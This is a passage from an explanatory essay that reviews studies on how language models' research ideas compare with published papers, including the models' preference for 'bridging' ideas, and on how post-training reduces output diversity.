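Developers can also label each training example, such as a document or a game, by quality. The model learns what usually follows each label, and users then ask for output with the highest label. The model is still imitating, but it imitates only the better part of its data.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the case where a model imitates only successful attempts. Suppose a research project's chance of being labelled a success is proportional to its value. In the example, multiplying each type's share of projects by its value gives 0.6 × 1 for tweaks, 0.3 × 2 for extensions and 0.1 × 12 for ambitious questions. Ambitious questions are therefore a tenth of all projects but half of the successful ones. A model that imitates the successes exactly produces projects with an average value of 6.75, compared with 2.4 across all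 projects, without a judge at the end.

Russo proves that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate, but barely raises it when the choices succeed about equally often. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one.

Conference acceptance may be one of these uninformative labels, given how often NeurIPS committees disagreed about the same papers. If reviewers accept tweaks more readily than ambitious work, imitating accepted papers would also make a model less ambitious. Russo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only success as the label defines it.

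A stricter label, such as being among the most cited papers, can select for luck. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave close to 0 or 1. Imitating attempts that scored fairly well led to the reliable option. Imitating only those with extremely high scores favoured the variable options and did worse than choosing at random. A model that learned only from spectacular papers might likewise propose projects that usually fail and only rarely succeed spectacularly.

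### When the best examples are few

Imitating successes makes a rare choice more common, but it can still be rare. Suppose ambitious questions made up 0.1% of projects instead of 10%, and tweaks were still twice as common as extensions. Ambitious questions would then be only 0.9% of the successes. A kind of project that nobody had tried would not appear among the successes.

Narrower labels give a model fewer examples to learn from. Very few papers win a Test of Time Award, for example, so asking for a broader category may work better. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a language model that learned from text sorted into five quality tiers. Asking for the second-highest tier gave the best average score across the paper's tests, 53.1, compared with 46.8 when the request named no tier. The highest tier was best on only some tasks, such as school mathematics.

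Asking a model for better results than any in its data has less predictable effects. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a model trained on recorded attempts at video games and other tasks, each labelled with its score. In the game Seaquest, the model beat the highest score in its data when asked for a higher one. But in a theoretical analysis, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) finds that the standard method can do no better than the best recorded attempt when the requested score is one in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that training does not determine what a model does when the requested score is far above those in the data. Someone who asks a language model for a paper better than any in the literature might therefore get one that only sounds like a breakthrough.

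A chess system trained to imitate humans closely matched weaker players but fell short of very strong ones. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained the system, Allie, on 91 million Lichess games labelled with both players' ratings. When Allie imitated players at its opponents' level, it performed at 1134 against opponents rated about 1100. When it was told to play at 2500, a rating in the top 0.4% on Lichess, and always made its most probable move, it performed at only about 2260 against opponents at that level. The team says the supply of human games limits Allie more than the model's size does.

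The team closed the gap without adding expert games, so a shortage of them was probably not the whole problem. They let Allie examine possible continuations and compare them using its own estimate of who was winning, also learned from human games. Its performance against 2500-rated opponents rose to 2528. A model that chose research projects this way would need a similarly reliable estimate of how each project would turn out, but it would have far fewer finished projects to learn from than Allie had games.

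## How closely AI research ideas resemble published papers

If a language model had learned to write the typical paper, its research ideas should look like published papers, or like an exaggerated version of them. Several teams compared the two in 2026, and they measured three different kinds of resemblance:

- whether a model's ideas contain the same mix of kinds as the literature
- how close each idea stays to the papers the model started from
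- how well the ideas match what researchers in the field publish next

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it copied last year's abstracts word for word, it would reproduce the mix perfectly and never go beyond its starting papers, but it would predict little of next year's work.

### Two numbers for comparing mixes

Suppose researchers sort ideas into three kinds, A, B and C. Human papers are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, while a model's ideas are 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences:

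(|0.5 − 0.8| + |0.3 − 0.1| + |0.2 − 0.1|) / 2 = 0.3

30% of the model's ideas would have to be of a different kind to match the human mix. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no kinds in common.

Normalised entropy describes how evenly a single mix is spread. With n kinds that have shares p₁ to pₙ, it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

which gives about 0.94 for the human papers and 0.58 for the model. Entropy takes no account of which kind is the favourite, so a second model that mostly proposes C can have the same entropy as the first:

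| | A | B | C | Distance from human papers | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.94 |
| First model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Second model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.58 |

The two models propose equally narrow ranges of ideas. The first proposes the kind of idea most common in human papers even more often than people do, as it would if it had learned to imitate the typical paper. The second concentrates on the rarest kind, which imitating the typical paper would not explain.

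### A favourite kind of idea that is uncommon in papers

To compare the mix of AI ideas with the mix of human ones, Chen and colleagues gave models roughly the starting point that human authors had. For each of their 11,683 papers, a language model extracted the main idea and identified the earlier works that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed one new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the AI ideas by the same seven motives and seven types of contribution used for the human ideas.

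One of the motives is bridging. A bridging idea justifies itself by connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence. The others include explaining a contradiction, dropping an unrealistic assumption and reducing a cost. The models proposed bridging ideas about four to five times as often as the human authors:

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging as the motive | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
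| Combining or unifying earlier work as the contribution | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motives | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of contributions | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Distance from human motives | 0 | 0.348–0.521 |
| Distance from human contributions | 0 | 0.211–0.391 |

The gap was wider in machine learning, which made up about half of the papers. Bridging motivated 14.0% of human ideas in that field and between 58.7% and 82.3% of model ideas. For eight of the nine models, this surplus accounts for the whole distance between the model's mix of motives and the human mix, to within rounding. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a bridging surplus of 44.7 percentage points and a distance of 0.447, so no other motive was more common in its ideas than in the human ones.

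Chen and colleagues also reduced each human idea and each idea from two models to one sentence and compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the model ideas but only 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.92% of the model ideas and 9.13% of the human ones. In the chart example, an integrating proposal might combine the cropping system with separate work on reading tables. If cropping often cut off the legend, a replacing proposal might substitute a step that keeps it.

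*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models the earlier works that had most influenced a recent AI paper and asked for the new paper's title and abstract. In one example, the paper was about detecting when a language model lacks the information to answer a question, and it identified a direction in the model's internal activity that signals an unanswerable question. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead proposed a "unified framework" that combined insights from two of the earlier works. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also search the older literature, proposed nearly the same idea as the paper. An AI judge gave the agent's proposal 9 out of 10 for similarity, compared with 4 for GPT-4o's. This example shows that a current model can do more than combine its sources, but it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds, because the team chose it as an illustration.

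A bridging idea is not necessarily superficial. GPT-5.4-mini scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, even though almost half of them were bridging ideas. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 20.6% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, as superficial combinations. Bridging ideas can also be very ambitious, such as Claude Shannon's combination of probability theory and electrical engineering.

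The instructions could have encouraged bridging, because they described the model as a scientist skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and told it to "synthesize the research gap". So Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with more neutral wording. Bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording does not explain much of the bridging. Neither fuller summaries of the earlier works nor step-by-step reasoning brought the ideas closer to the human mix.

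### Why exaggerating the literature would not produce this

Bridging is the motive for 12.1% of these papers. It cannot be the most common of the seven motives, because their average share is 14.3%. A model that faithfully imitated these papers would propose bridging ideas 12.1% of the time.

An imitator that exaggerated the papers would propose bridging ideas even less often. When post-training or a low temperature raises every motive's share to the same power and rescales the results, share shifts from the rarer motives to the most common ones. In a mix with an entropy of 0.926, any motive that starts below about 16.5% (7^−0.926) keeps losing share as the power increases. Bridging starts below that threshold and below the corresponding 15.7% threshold in machine learning.

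The models' ideas are therefore less varied than the literature, but they concentrate on a kind of idea that is uncommon there. This is poor evidence that models copy the typical paper, because a model that did so would favour ideas that are already common. The pattern is reversed for null hypotheses, which Bao and colleagues studied and which are rare in papers and even rarer from models. A kind of idea's rarity in the literature evidently does not determine whether models will propose it more or less often than people do.

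The copying view fits better when ideas are sorted into broader categories. For IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues divided proposals and 2026 papers into methods, empirical analyses, artifacts such as datasets and software, theory, and position papers. The models generally proposed new methods more often than people did, and they rarely proposed theory. In every research area, at least 99% of the proposals from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were methods. Methods are probably also the most common kind of human paper, and if so, this is the exaggeration the copying view predicts.

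The one exception was research on automating science, where two of the six models proposed more artifacts than the human authors did. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, often proposed building new benchmarks. Building a benchmark made up 13% to 27% of the method labels on its proposals, depending on the setup, compared with 7% for the human papers.

Both results could be true of the same model. It may have learned that machine learning papers usually introduce a method, since this is obvious from almost any abstract. It may not have learned the more varied reasons that lead people to a particular method.

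### How far ideas move from their starting papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured how far apart texts were in meaning instead of counting labels. They gave AI systems sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas in 12 fields. The systems combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, which ranged from a single prompt to a discussion among simulated researchers. Tang and Yang then converted each idea and paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction.

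| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common keywords that the ideas cover | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the breadth row are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

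AI ideas were less broad than published papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were slightly broader, by 0.008, but they were still closer to their starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords. Computer science followed the general pattern, with AI ideas 0.032 less broad and 0.069 closer to their starting papers.

The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the models, which were asked for ideas grounded in the five starting papers. A later paper counts if it cites just one of the five, perhaps for a minor technique, and its authors weren't told to build on the set. The setup also mattered a lot. The average distance rose from 0.265 with a single prompt to 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, in which a simulated postdoc and doctoral student discuss a plan, so most of the gap disappeared. Agent Laboratory's instructions include a request for something "very innovative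 and unlike anything seen before".

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea's research question and method with those in its five starting papers. It found that 90.4% of the ideas used a new method, but only 10.5% asked a new question. In computer science, the ideas almost always kept an existing question. Of the results in these studies, this one most resembles the invented chart paper, which applied an altered method to a known task.

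A human comparison would make this evidence stronger. Tang and Yang do not report how many of the later human papers asked a new question, and that share could also be low, since researchers often work on one problem for years. The labels are also imperfect. Three language models judged whether each idea's question was new, and all three agreed on 74.0% of the ideas.

Staying close to five papers does not mean repeating the literature. Zhong and colleagues checked for repetition by reducing each document to five parts: its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then judged whether two documents agreed on each part. Agreement on a part counted for more if it was rare among human papers, with a weight of

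w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree with a similar 2026 paper on that part. In research on machine learning systems, for example, 28.3% agreed on the problem and 4.0% on the approach, which gives weights of about 1.8 and 4.6.

By this measure, the 2026 papers on automating science shared 10.3% of their content with earlier papers, while proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash shared 4.2% to 6.3%. Zhong and colleagues trace the difference mainly to approaches and research plans. Among the human papers, 3.4% repeated an earlier approach, compared with at most about 0.5% of the proposals, and 3.0% repeated an earlier plan, compared with at most about 0.1% of the proposals.

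So the model was not restating published work. Zhong and colleagues point out that this does not make its proposals more original, because research groups often publish follow-ups to their own projects. A proposal can also overlap very little with earlier work because it contains arbitrary details that nobody would want to try.

### Predicting what a field publishes next

IdeaTaste mainly tests whether models anticipate human research. Six models with access to the literature up to the end of 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. Zhong and colleagues compared these with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 and calculated how much of the papers' content the proposals covered.

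The human level is how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, these papers covered only about 12% of one another's content. The proposals covered about 2%, or 18% of the human level. On citations, they reached 26% of the human level. No model reached half of the human level on either measure in any area.

The human level is not quite a fair target for the models. Researchers who published in August 2026 could read papers from March, but the models could not. There were also more human papers, between 1,136 and 5,188 in each area, while the main comparison used sets of 300 proposals. This size difference seems to matter little, because sets up to 17 times larger matched only slightly better.

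The proposals matched fewer approaches than problems, partly because approaches are more specific. The human papers also matched each other less often on approaches than on problems. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on every part, so it was not especially weak on approaches.

Llama 4 Scout also matched more human ideas than any other model, although reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Its training data end in August 2024, so it could not have been trained on the papers. The two models from before 2026 averaged 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four newer models, some of which may have been trained on some of the papers. In Tang and Yang's study, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, also came closest to human coverage of the following year's keywords.

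One possible reason is that weaker models write vaguer proposals. Many future papers will match a proposal to improve how models read charts, and very few will match a proposal to crop each chart to the relevant region. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They had models make five forecasts at a time for 52 machine learning topics, and counted a success if at least one forecast matched a paper from roughly the next four months:

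| Model | Success rate from recent abstracts | Success rate from a one-paragraph summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 95% |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so it would be surprising if it understood the future of machine learning better than GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, which ignored whether the forecasts had succeeded, found that the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were broader. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

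The 95% success rate is compatible with the 18% in IdeaTaste because the tests are very different. Li and colleagues counted a success if at least one of five forecasts resembled any of the papers in a set that averaged about 313. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the research published in a whole area over eight months was covered by the proposals.

Ajith and colleagues made the task easier by telling models which earlier works had most influenced each real paper. GPT-5's version of the abstract averaged 5.6 for similarity to the real one on a scale from 1 to 10, while a randomly chosen influential work averaged 4.3. GPT-5's version was therefore only a little more similar to the new paper than its sources were. When they simulated a whole year of AI research in this way, the resulting papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones.

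### Whether the unmatched proposals are any good

A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that people overlooked. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without saying which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other group. The scores below are out of 100:

| | Human papers | AI proposals | Gap |
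|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, matched | 50.0 | 39.2 | 10.8 |
| Overall rating, unmatched | 49.0 | 37.9 | 11.0 |
| Expected success, matched | 69.0 | 54.2 | 14.8 |
| Expected success, unmatched | 72.4 | 46.6 | 25.8 |

The unmatched proposals had almost the same overall ratings as the matched ones, but reviewers thought they were less likely to work. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker research directions rather than missed opportunities.

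This seems right on average, but the gap in expected success is probably too large. The reviewers saw abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. They also guessed AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of human papers, so the review was not very blind. The gap grew from 14.8 to 25.8, and about a third of that increase came from higher scores for the unmatched human papers.

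The averages also combine models with very different scores. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, though not for expected success. The sample included only 16 of its proposals.

Studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues also suggest that AI ideas seem better when read than when carried out. Experts at first rated the models' ideas above human ones, but Zhong and colleagues report that this advantage narrowed once people had carried the ideas out. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness in judging ideas by their text. They paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas, and a judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 pairs.

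### Published papers as a measure of human ideas

People abandon or reject many ideas for each one they publish. Dahl (2026) argues that this filtering could explain much of the difference Chen and colleagues found. Bridging ideas are easy to think of and, when they are weak, easy to reject. People might therefore propose them as often as models do, but seldom publish them.

If people's first ideas contained as much bridging as the models' ideas, then by Chen and colleagues' figures this filter would have to make bridging ideas 6 to 13 times less likely than other ideas to reach publication. In machine learning, it would have to make them 9 to 29 times less likely. The lower figures seem possible, since researchers drop most of their ideas very early, but the higher ones are hard to believe.

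Dahl proposes giving human researchers the same sets of earlier works and asking them for their first ideas. Rejected submissions and unfunded proposals would also help. ICLR's rejected submissions are already public, so someone could check soon whether they contain more bridging than accepted papers.

Even if Dahl is right, models' ideas would resemble human brainstorming rather than copy the typical accepted paper, and brainstorming makes up much less of their training text than papers do. Dahl's argument mainly weakens the claim that people have broader taste than models.

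The larger problem with this inference is that models learn from more than accepted papers. Chen and colleagues used papers from three selective conferences and one journal, but pretraining data also includes weaker papers, literature reviews and discussions of future work. If bridging is the most common motive in that other text, imitation could still explain the models' preference for it.

Ideas also change during a project. Li and Chen describe a project on generating text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. The researchers began with an existing network that either writes a word itself or copies one from the table. Their first results showed that copying was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing fluent language was not. They replaced the part that writes with a pretrained language model and kept the rest.

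This "replace" idea came from an experiment. The models in Chen and colleagues' study had only titles and abstracts, which rarely show which part of a system is failing, so some of the difference between "integrate" and "replace" may reflect what the human researchers had learned from their own experiments.

The labelling could have widened the gap too. The language model that extracted the human ideas was told to describe how each paper departed from earlier work. This could have made the human ideas sound more like replacements, while the request to "synthesize" pushed the models' ideas the other way. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and agreed with them closely, but they could see GPT-5.4-mini's answer before judging it. Such errors could change the exact percentages, but they would have to be very large to turn 14% into 59%.

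The choice of models also limits the results. Four of Tang and Yang's five models had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for about 1% of the runs. Chen and colleagues included stronger models, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the motives closest to the human mix. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was further from the human mix than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

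None of these studies identified which papers were about improving benchmark results. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, bridging could include both uniting two fields and combining two existing modules to gain another 1.6 points on a chart benchmark. The models' preference for bridging therefore doesn't show whether their proposals are more or less ambitious than published papers.

Chen and colleagues' pairs of human and AI ideas would suit a more direct test. Readers could mark whether each idea mainly promises a higher score on an existing benchmark, without knowing who wrote it. If the share of such ideas were clearly higher among the AI ideas, that would support the view that models learn unambitious choices from papers, and it would be much stronger evidence than any of the current measurements.

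## Whether papers or later training make AI ideas narrow

Language models' research ideas are less varied than published papers. Roughly half to two-thirds of them set out to connect separate work, compared with about one human paper in eight. At least four things could cause this, and each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training papers | A model is already narrow after pretraining, and it favours kinds of idea that are common in its papers |
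| Preference training | A model has varied ideas after pretraining and loses variety when developers train it on people's choices |
| The request | Different wording or background material gets a wider range of ideas from the same model |
| Missing knowledge | Researchers who see only the same abstracts also have narrow ideas, and models that see notes on failed experiments have wider ones |

These causes can also combine. If a model becomes narrow after pretraining, people's preferences are not necessarily the cause, because preference training is only one part of post-training.

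### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. It used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The test compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. Two pretrained-only models calculated how probable each answer was. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful.

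The team describes a rating as

reward = quality + α log p

where p is the probability that the pretrained model gives the answer and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. It would be 0 if familiarity made no difference, and the two estimates were 0.57 and 0.65. Preference training raises the reward but also applies a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

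p^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only p^γ matters. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and training squares every probability, which in the hypothetical literature raised benchmark improvements from 50% of proposals to about 80%. (The estimates of α don't reveal γ for a real model, because they use the average probability per token rather than the probability of a whole answer.)

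Sharpening makes uncommon kinds of idea rarer, so familiarity alone can explain why models favour bridging ideas only if the models already favoured them after pretraining. But the quality term could make even a rare kind of idea common. Raters might think a proposal is better if it connects several papers, perhaps because it sounds thorough. Zhang and colleagues did not study research proposals, so this is only a possibility.

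### The same model before and after post-training

Researchers can hold the training papers constant by comparing a pretrained-only model with its own later versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each version gave 16 answers to every request in 15 sets of tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning remained after each stage:

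| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Rewards for checked results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | 93% |

Post-training removed about two-thirds of the variety from the Think and Instruct versions, although all the versions had learned from the same papers. This is good evidence that later training can make a model much narrower. It is weaker evidence that preference training in particular does so, because nearly all of the variety that the Think version lost disappeared while it was imitating example answers from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think version and regained some variety when it learned from a wider range of sources.

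Poems that Zhang and colleagues collected from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, show a similar pattern. The poems' diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after imitation training and then to 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the fall came before preference training. Preferences could still have contributed indirectly because, as Bisht and colleagues point out, a model that imitates a preference-trained model can inherit its narrowness.

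Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which imitating example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The breadth of the example answers might explain why the results differ, as it seems to for Olmo 3.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Among 16 stories, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time. A pretrained model's research proposals might likewise be more varied mainly because more of them are bad.

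In comparisons of pretrained-only and post-trained models, a difference in prompt wording can look like an effect of training, because a pretrained-only model needs a text to continue while a post-trained model usually gets an instruction. *Mind the Gap* (2025) dealt with this by giving post-trained models both kinds of prompt. The post-trained models' stories were less varied than the pretrained models' on every measure, and the chat format usually reduced variety further.

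Asking for several answers with probabilities can also bring back some of the variety that post-training hides. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Ordinary requests for one state repeatedly produced California and Texas. For Tulu 3's poems, asking for several answers with probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity.

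*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a more extreme case. When models had to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the most likely option was over a million times as probable as the alternative, so no temperature setting available to users could even out the choice.

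None of these studies tested research ideas. They make post-training a plausible cause of the narrowness, but they can't show whether a pretrained-only model would also propose too many bridging ideas.

### Why 12 models had similar ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. They tested more than 70 models, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers. The team also found that models built to predict people's ratings did so less well when people disagreed about the answers, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Training a language model to score well with such a predictor could favour one taste over another that is equally reasonable.

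Bisht and colleagues applied the idea to science. They tested three models each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers about AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the paper's hypothesis. In the other, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

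The recovery task has a right answer, so models should agree on it. The other task is open-ended, but the new hypotheses were also quite similar. The table gives their average similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest possible score:

| New hypotheses compared | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
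| Same paper, different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Models from different companies scored 0.77 and 0.81 when recovering a hypothesis, so they agreed only somewhat more when there was a right answer to find than when there was not.

The team also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contained. When all ten came from one model, the estimate was 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology. When each came from a different model, the estimates rose to 3.6 and 3.1. Using more models therefore increased variety only a little.

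Shared papers could explain this agreement, because all four companies presumably train their models on much of the same scientific literature. Similar post-training could explain it equally well, because companies use related methods and their raters may share a taste for familiar text. Models from the same company were barely more alike than models from different companies, so one company's peculiar training is unlikely to be the cause. But this finding can't show whether the cause is the papers or post-training practices common to the whole industry.

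The request itself may be a third cause, since every model read the same paper and got the same instructions. Ten scientists asked to extend that paper might also have had similar ideas, but the experiment did not include any. Chen and colleagues did compare models with humans. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash based on the same earlier works had an average similarity of 0.83, while the human idea scored 0.72 with Qwen's and 0.78 with DeepSeek's. The two models' ideas were therefore closer to each other than to the human ones, though not by much in DeepSeek's case.

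Bisht and colleagues say their result is consistent with preference training reducing variety, which is fair. To test that explanation, they would also need to run the pretrained-only versions of the models.

### What fuller context did not fix

Chen and colleagues tested whether models have narrow ideas because abstracts tell them too little, and found that more information did not help. The test used 1,000 papers from their dataset, half from machine learning and half from *Nature Communications*. The models read the full text of each earlier work, summarised its motivation, method and main insight, and then proposed an idea from these summaries instead of the abstracts. Bridging ideas rose from 45.6% to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9% to 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which moved both models further from the mix of ideas in the human papers.

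This is evidence that a lack of published detail isn't what makes AI ideas narrow, but a lack of unpublished knowledge still could be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also draw on failed attempts, collaborators, reviewers' comments and long-term plans. A full paper contains little of this.

In their test, more neutral wording had only small effects on bridging, but the test was also limited. Both versions of the instructions gave the model several related papers and asked for one coherent idea based only on those papers, which could encourage bridging whatever verb the instructions use. A stronger test would give the model a single paper, or ask what it would remove from an existing method.

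The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same instructions had very different effects in different fields. Qwen3-8B proposed bridging ideas 73.8% of the time in machine learning but 24.3% for the *Nature Communications* papers. The human shares were much closer, at 14.0% and 10.2%.

This difference is also some evidence against the view that models copy papers. All nine of Chen and colleagues' main models were further from the human mix of motives in machine learning than in natural science. A model that simply copied what it read would probably match the human mix best in machine learning, because Bao and colleagues note that the preprint server where most machine learning papers appear dominates the scientific text in standard pretraining collections.

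### Whether reasoning widens or narrows ideas

Chen and colleagues also switched on the reasoning mode of two models:

| | Bridging as the motive | Combining or unifying as the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 71.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 59.1% | 30.7% |

The training papers can't explain these increases, since only the reasoning setting changed. Reasoning also reduced the share of Qwen's ideas that looked like superficial combinations from 20.6% to 11.0%, so the model bridged more often and did it better.

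Bao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their study, 5 reasoning models covered a wider range of hypotheses than 19 models that answered directly. Bao and colleagues warn that their data support no robust conclusion about whether the reasoning models were as varied as human authors.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues' models had to find a gap among about six papers, so more time to think gave them more time to look for connections. Bao and colleagues' models were given one scientific puzzle and some background, so they could use the extra time to consider rival explanations.

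The studies also measured different things, so a model's ideas could span a wider range of meanings on Bao and colleagues' measure but fall into fewer kinds on Chen and colleagues' measure. For example, a proposal to combine chart reading with eye tracking is far in meaning from one to combine protein folding with scheduling, but both are bridging ideas.

The choice of models could matter too. Bao and colleagues compared different models, which may differ in many ways besides whether they reason, while Chen and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning. The research field is a less likely explanation, because reasoning also raised Qwen's bridging share for the *Nature Communications* papers, from 24.3% to 55.5%.

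Other evidence doesn't favour either side. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think versions of Olmo 3 from reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the variety of final answers barely changed. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found no systematic link between reasoning and variety. Reasoning probably has no single effect on how varied a model's ideas are. Someone could test this by running the same models on both research tasks, with reasoning on and off, and scoring every idea on both measures.

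### Training models on different mixes of papers

The most convincing test would change the papers and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train several models on equal amounts of machine learning text. Papers about improving benchmark results would make up 20% of the papers for some models and 80% for others. The two sets of papers would need similar topics, dates and writing quality. Each model would propose projects after pretraining and again after identical post-training. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each proposal would then count the proposals that aim to improve benchmark results.

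| After pretraining | After post-training | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals follow the mix of papers | Proposals still follow it | Training papers |
| Proposals follow the mix of papers | All models make similar, narrow proposals | Post-training |
| All models make similar, narrow proposals | Little changes | The request, missing knowledge or text other than papers |

Papers and post-training could also reinforce each other. If benchmark improvements made up 20% of one model's training papers and 80% of another's, models that imitated their papers perfectly would propose benchmark improvements at those rates. If post-training then squared each model's probabilities of proposing a benchmark improvement and of proposing anything else, and rescaled them to sum to 100%, the rates would become about 6% and 94%, widening a difference that came from the papers.

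Nobody seems to have published this experiment. It would be expensive because researchers would have to train each model more than once to rule out chance differences between runs. They would also have to sort the papers, which takes the same kind of labelling that is still needed for a sound count of benchmark-improvement papers. And machine learning papers are a small part of pretraining text, so changing their mix might have little effect unless they appeared in training more often than usual.

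Karouzos and colleagues have done something close to the second half, by following one pretrained model through different kinds of post-training. An easy next step would be to give their versions of Olmo 3 the earlier works that Chen and colleagues collected, and ask each version to continue the same opening of a research proposal. If the pretrained-only version already wrote bridging proposals most of the time, post-training could not be the main cause. If such proposals became common only after post-training, researchers could search Olmo 3's public post-training data for similar ones, much as Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories to their source.

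## Training models to choose better research

Developers decide what post-training rewards. In 2026 several teams tried to teach models which research is worth doing, using signals other than the wording of papers. Each signal favours something different:

| Signal | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Citations | Ideas like those the field went on to cite |
| Later papers | Ideas that match what researchers published next |
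| Benchmark results | Ideas that score higher than a rival idea |
| One researcher's ratings | Ideas that this person likes |
| A proof checker or similar test | Correct solutions to a given problem |

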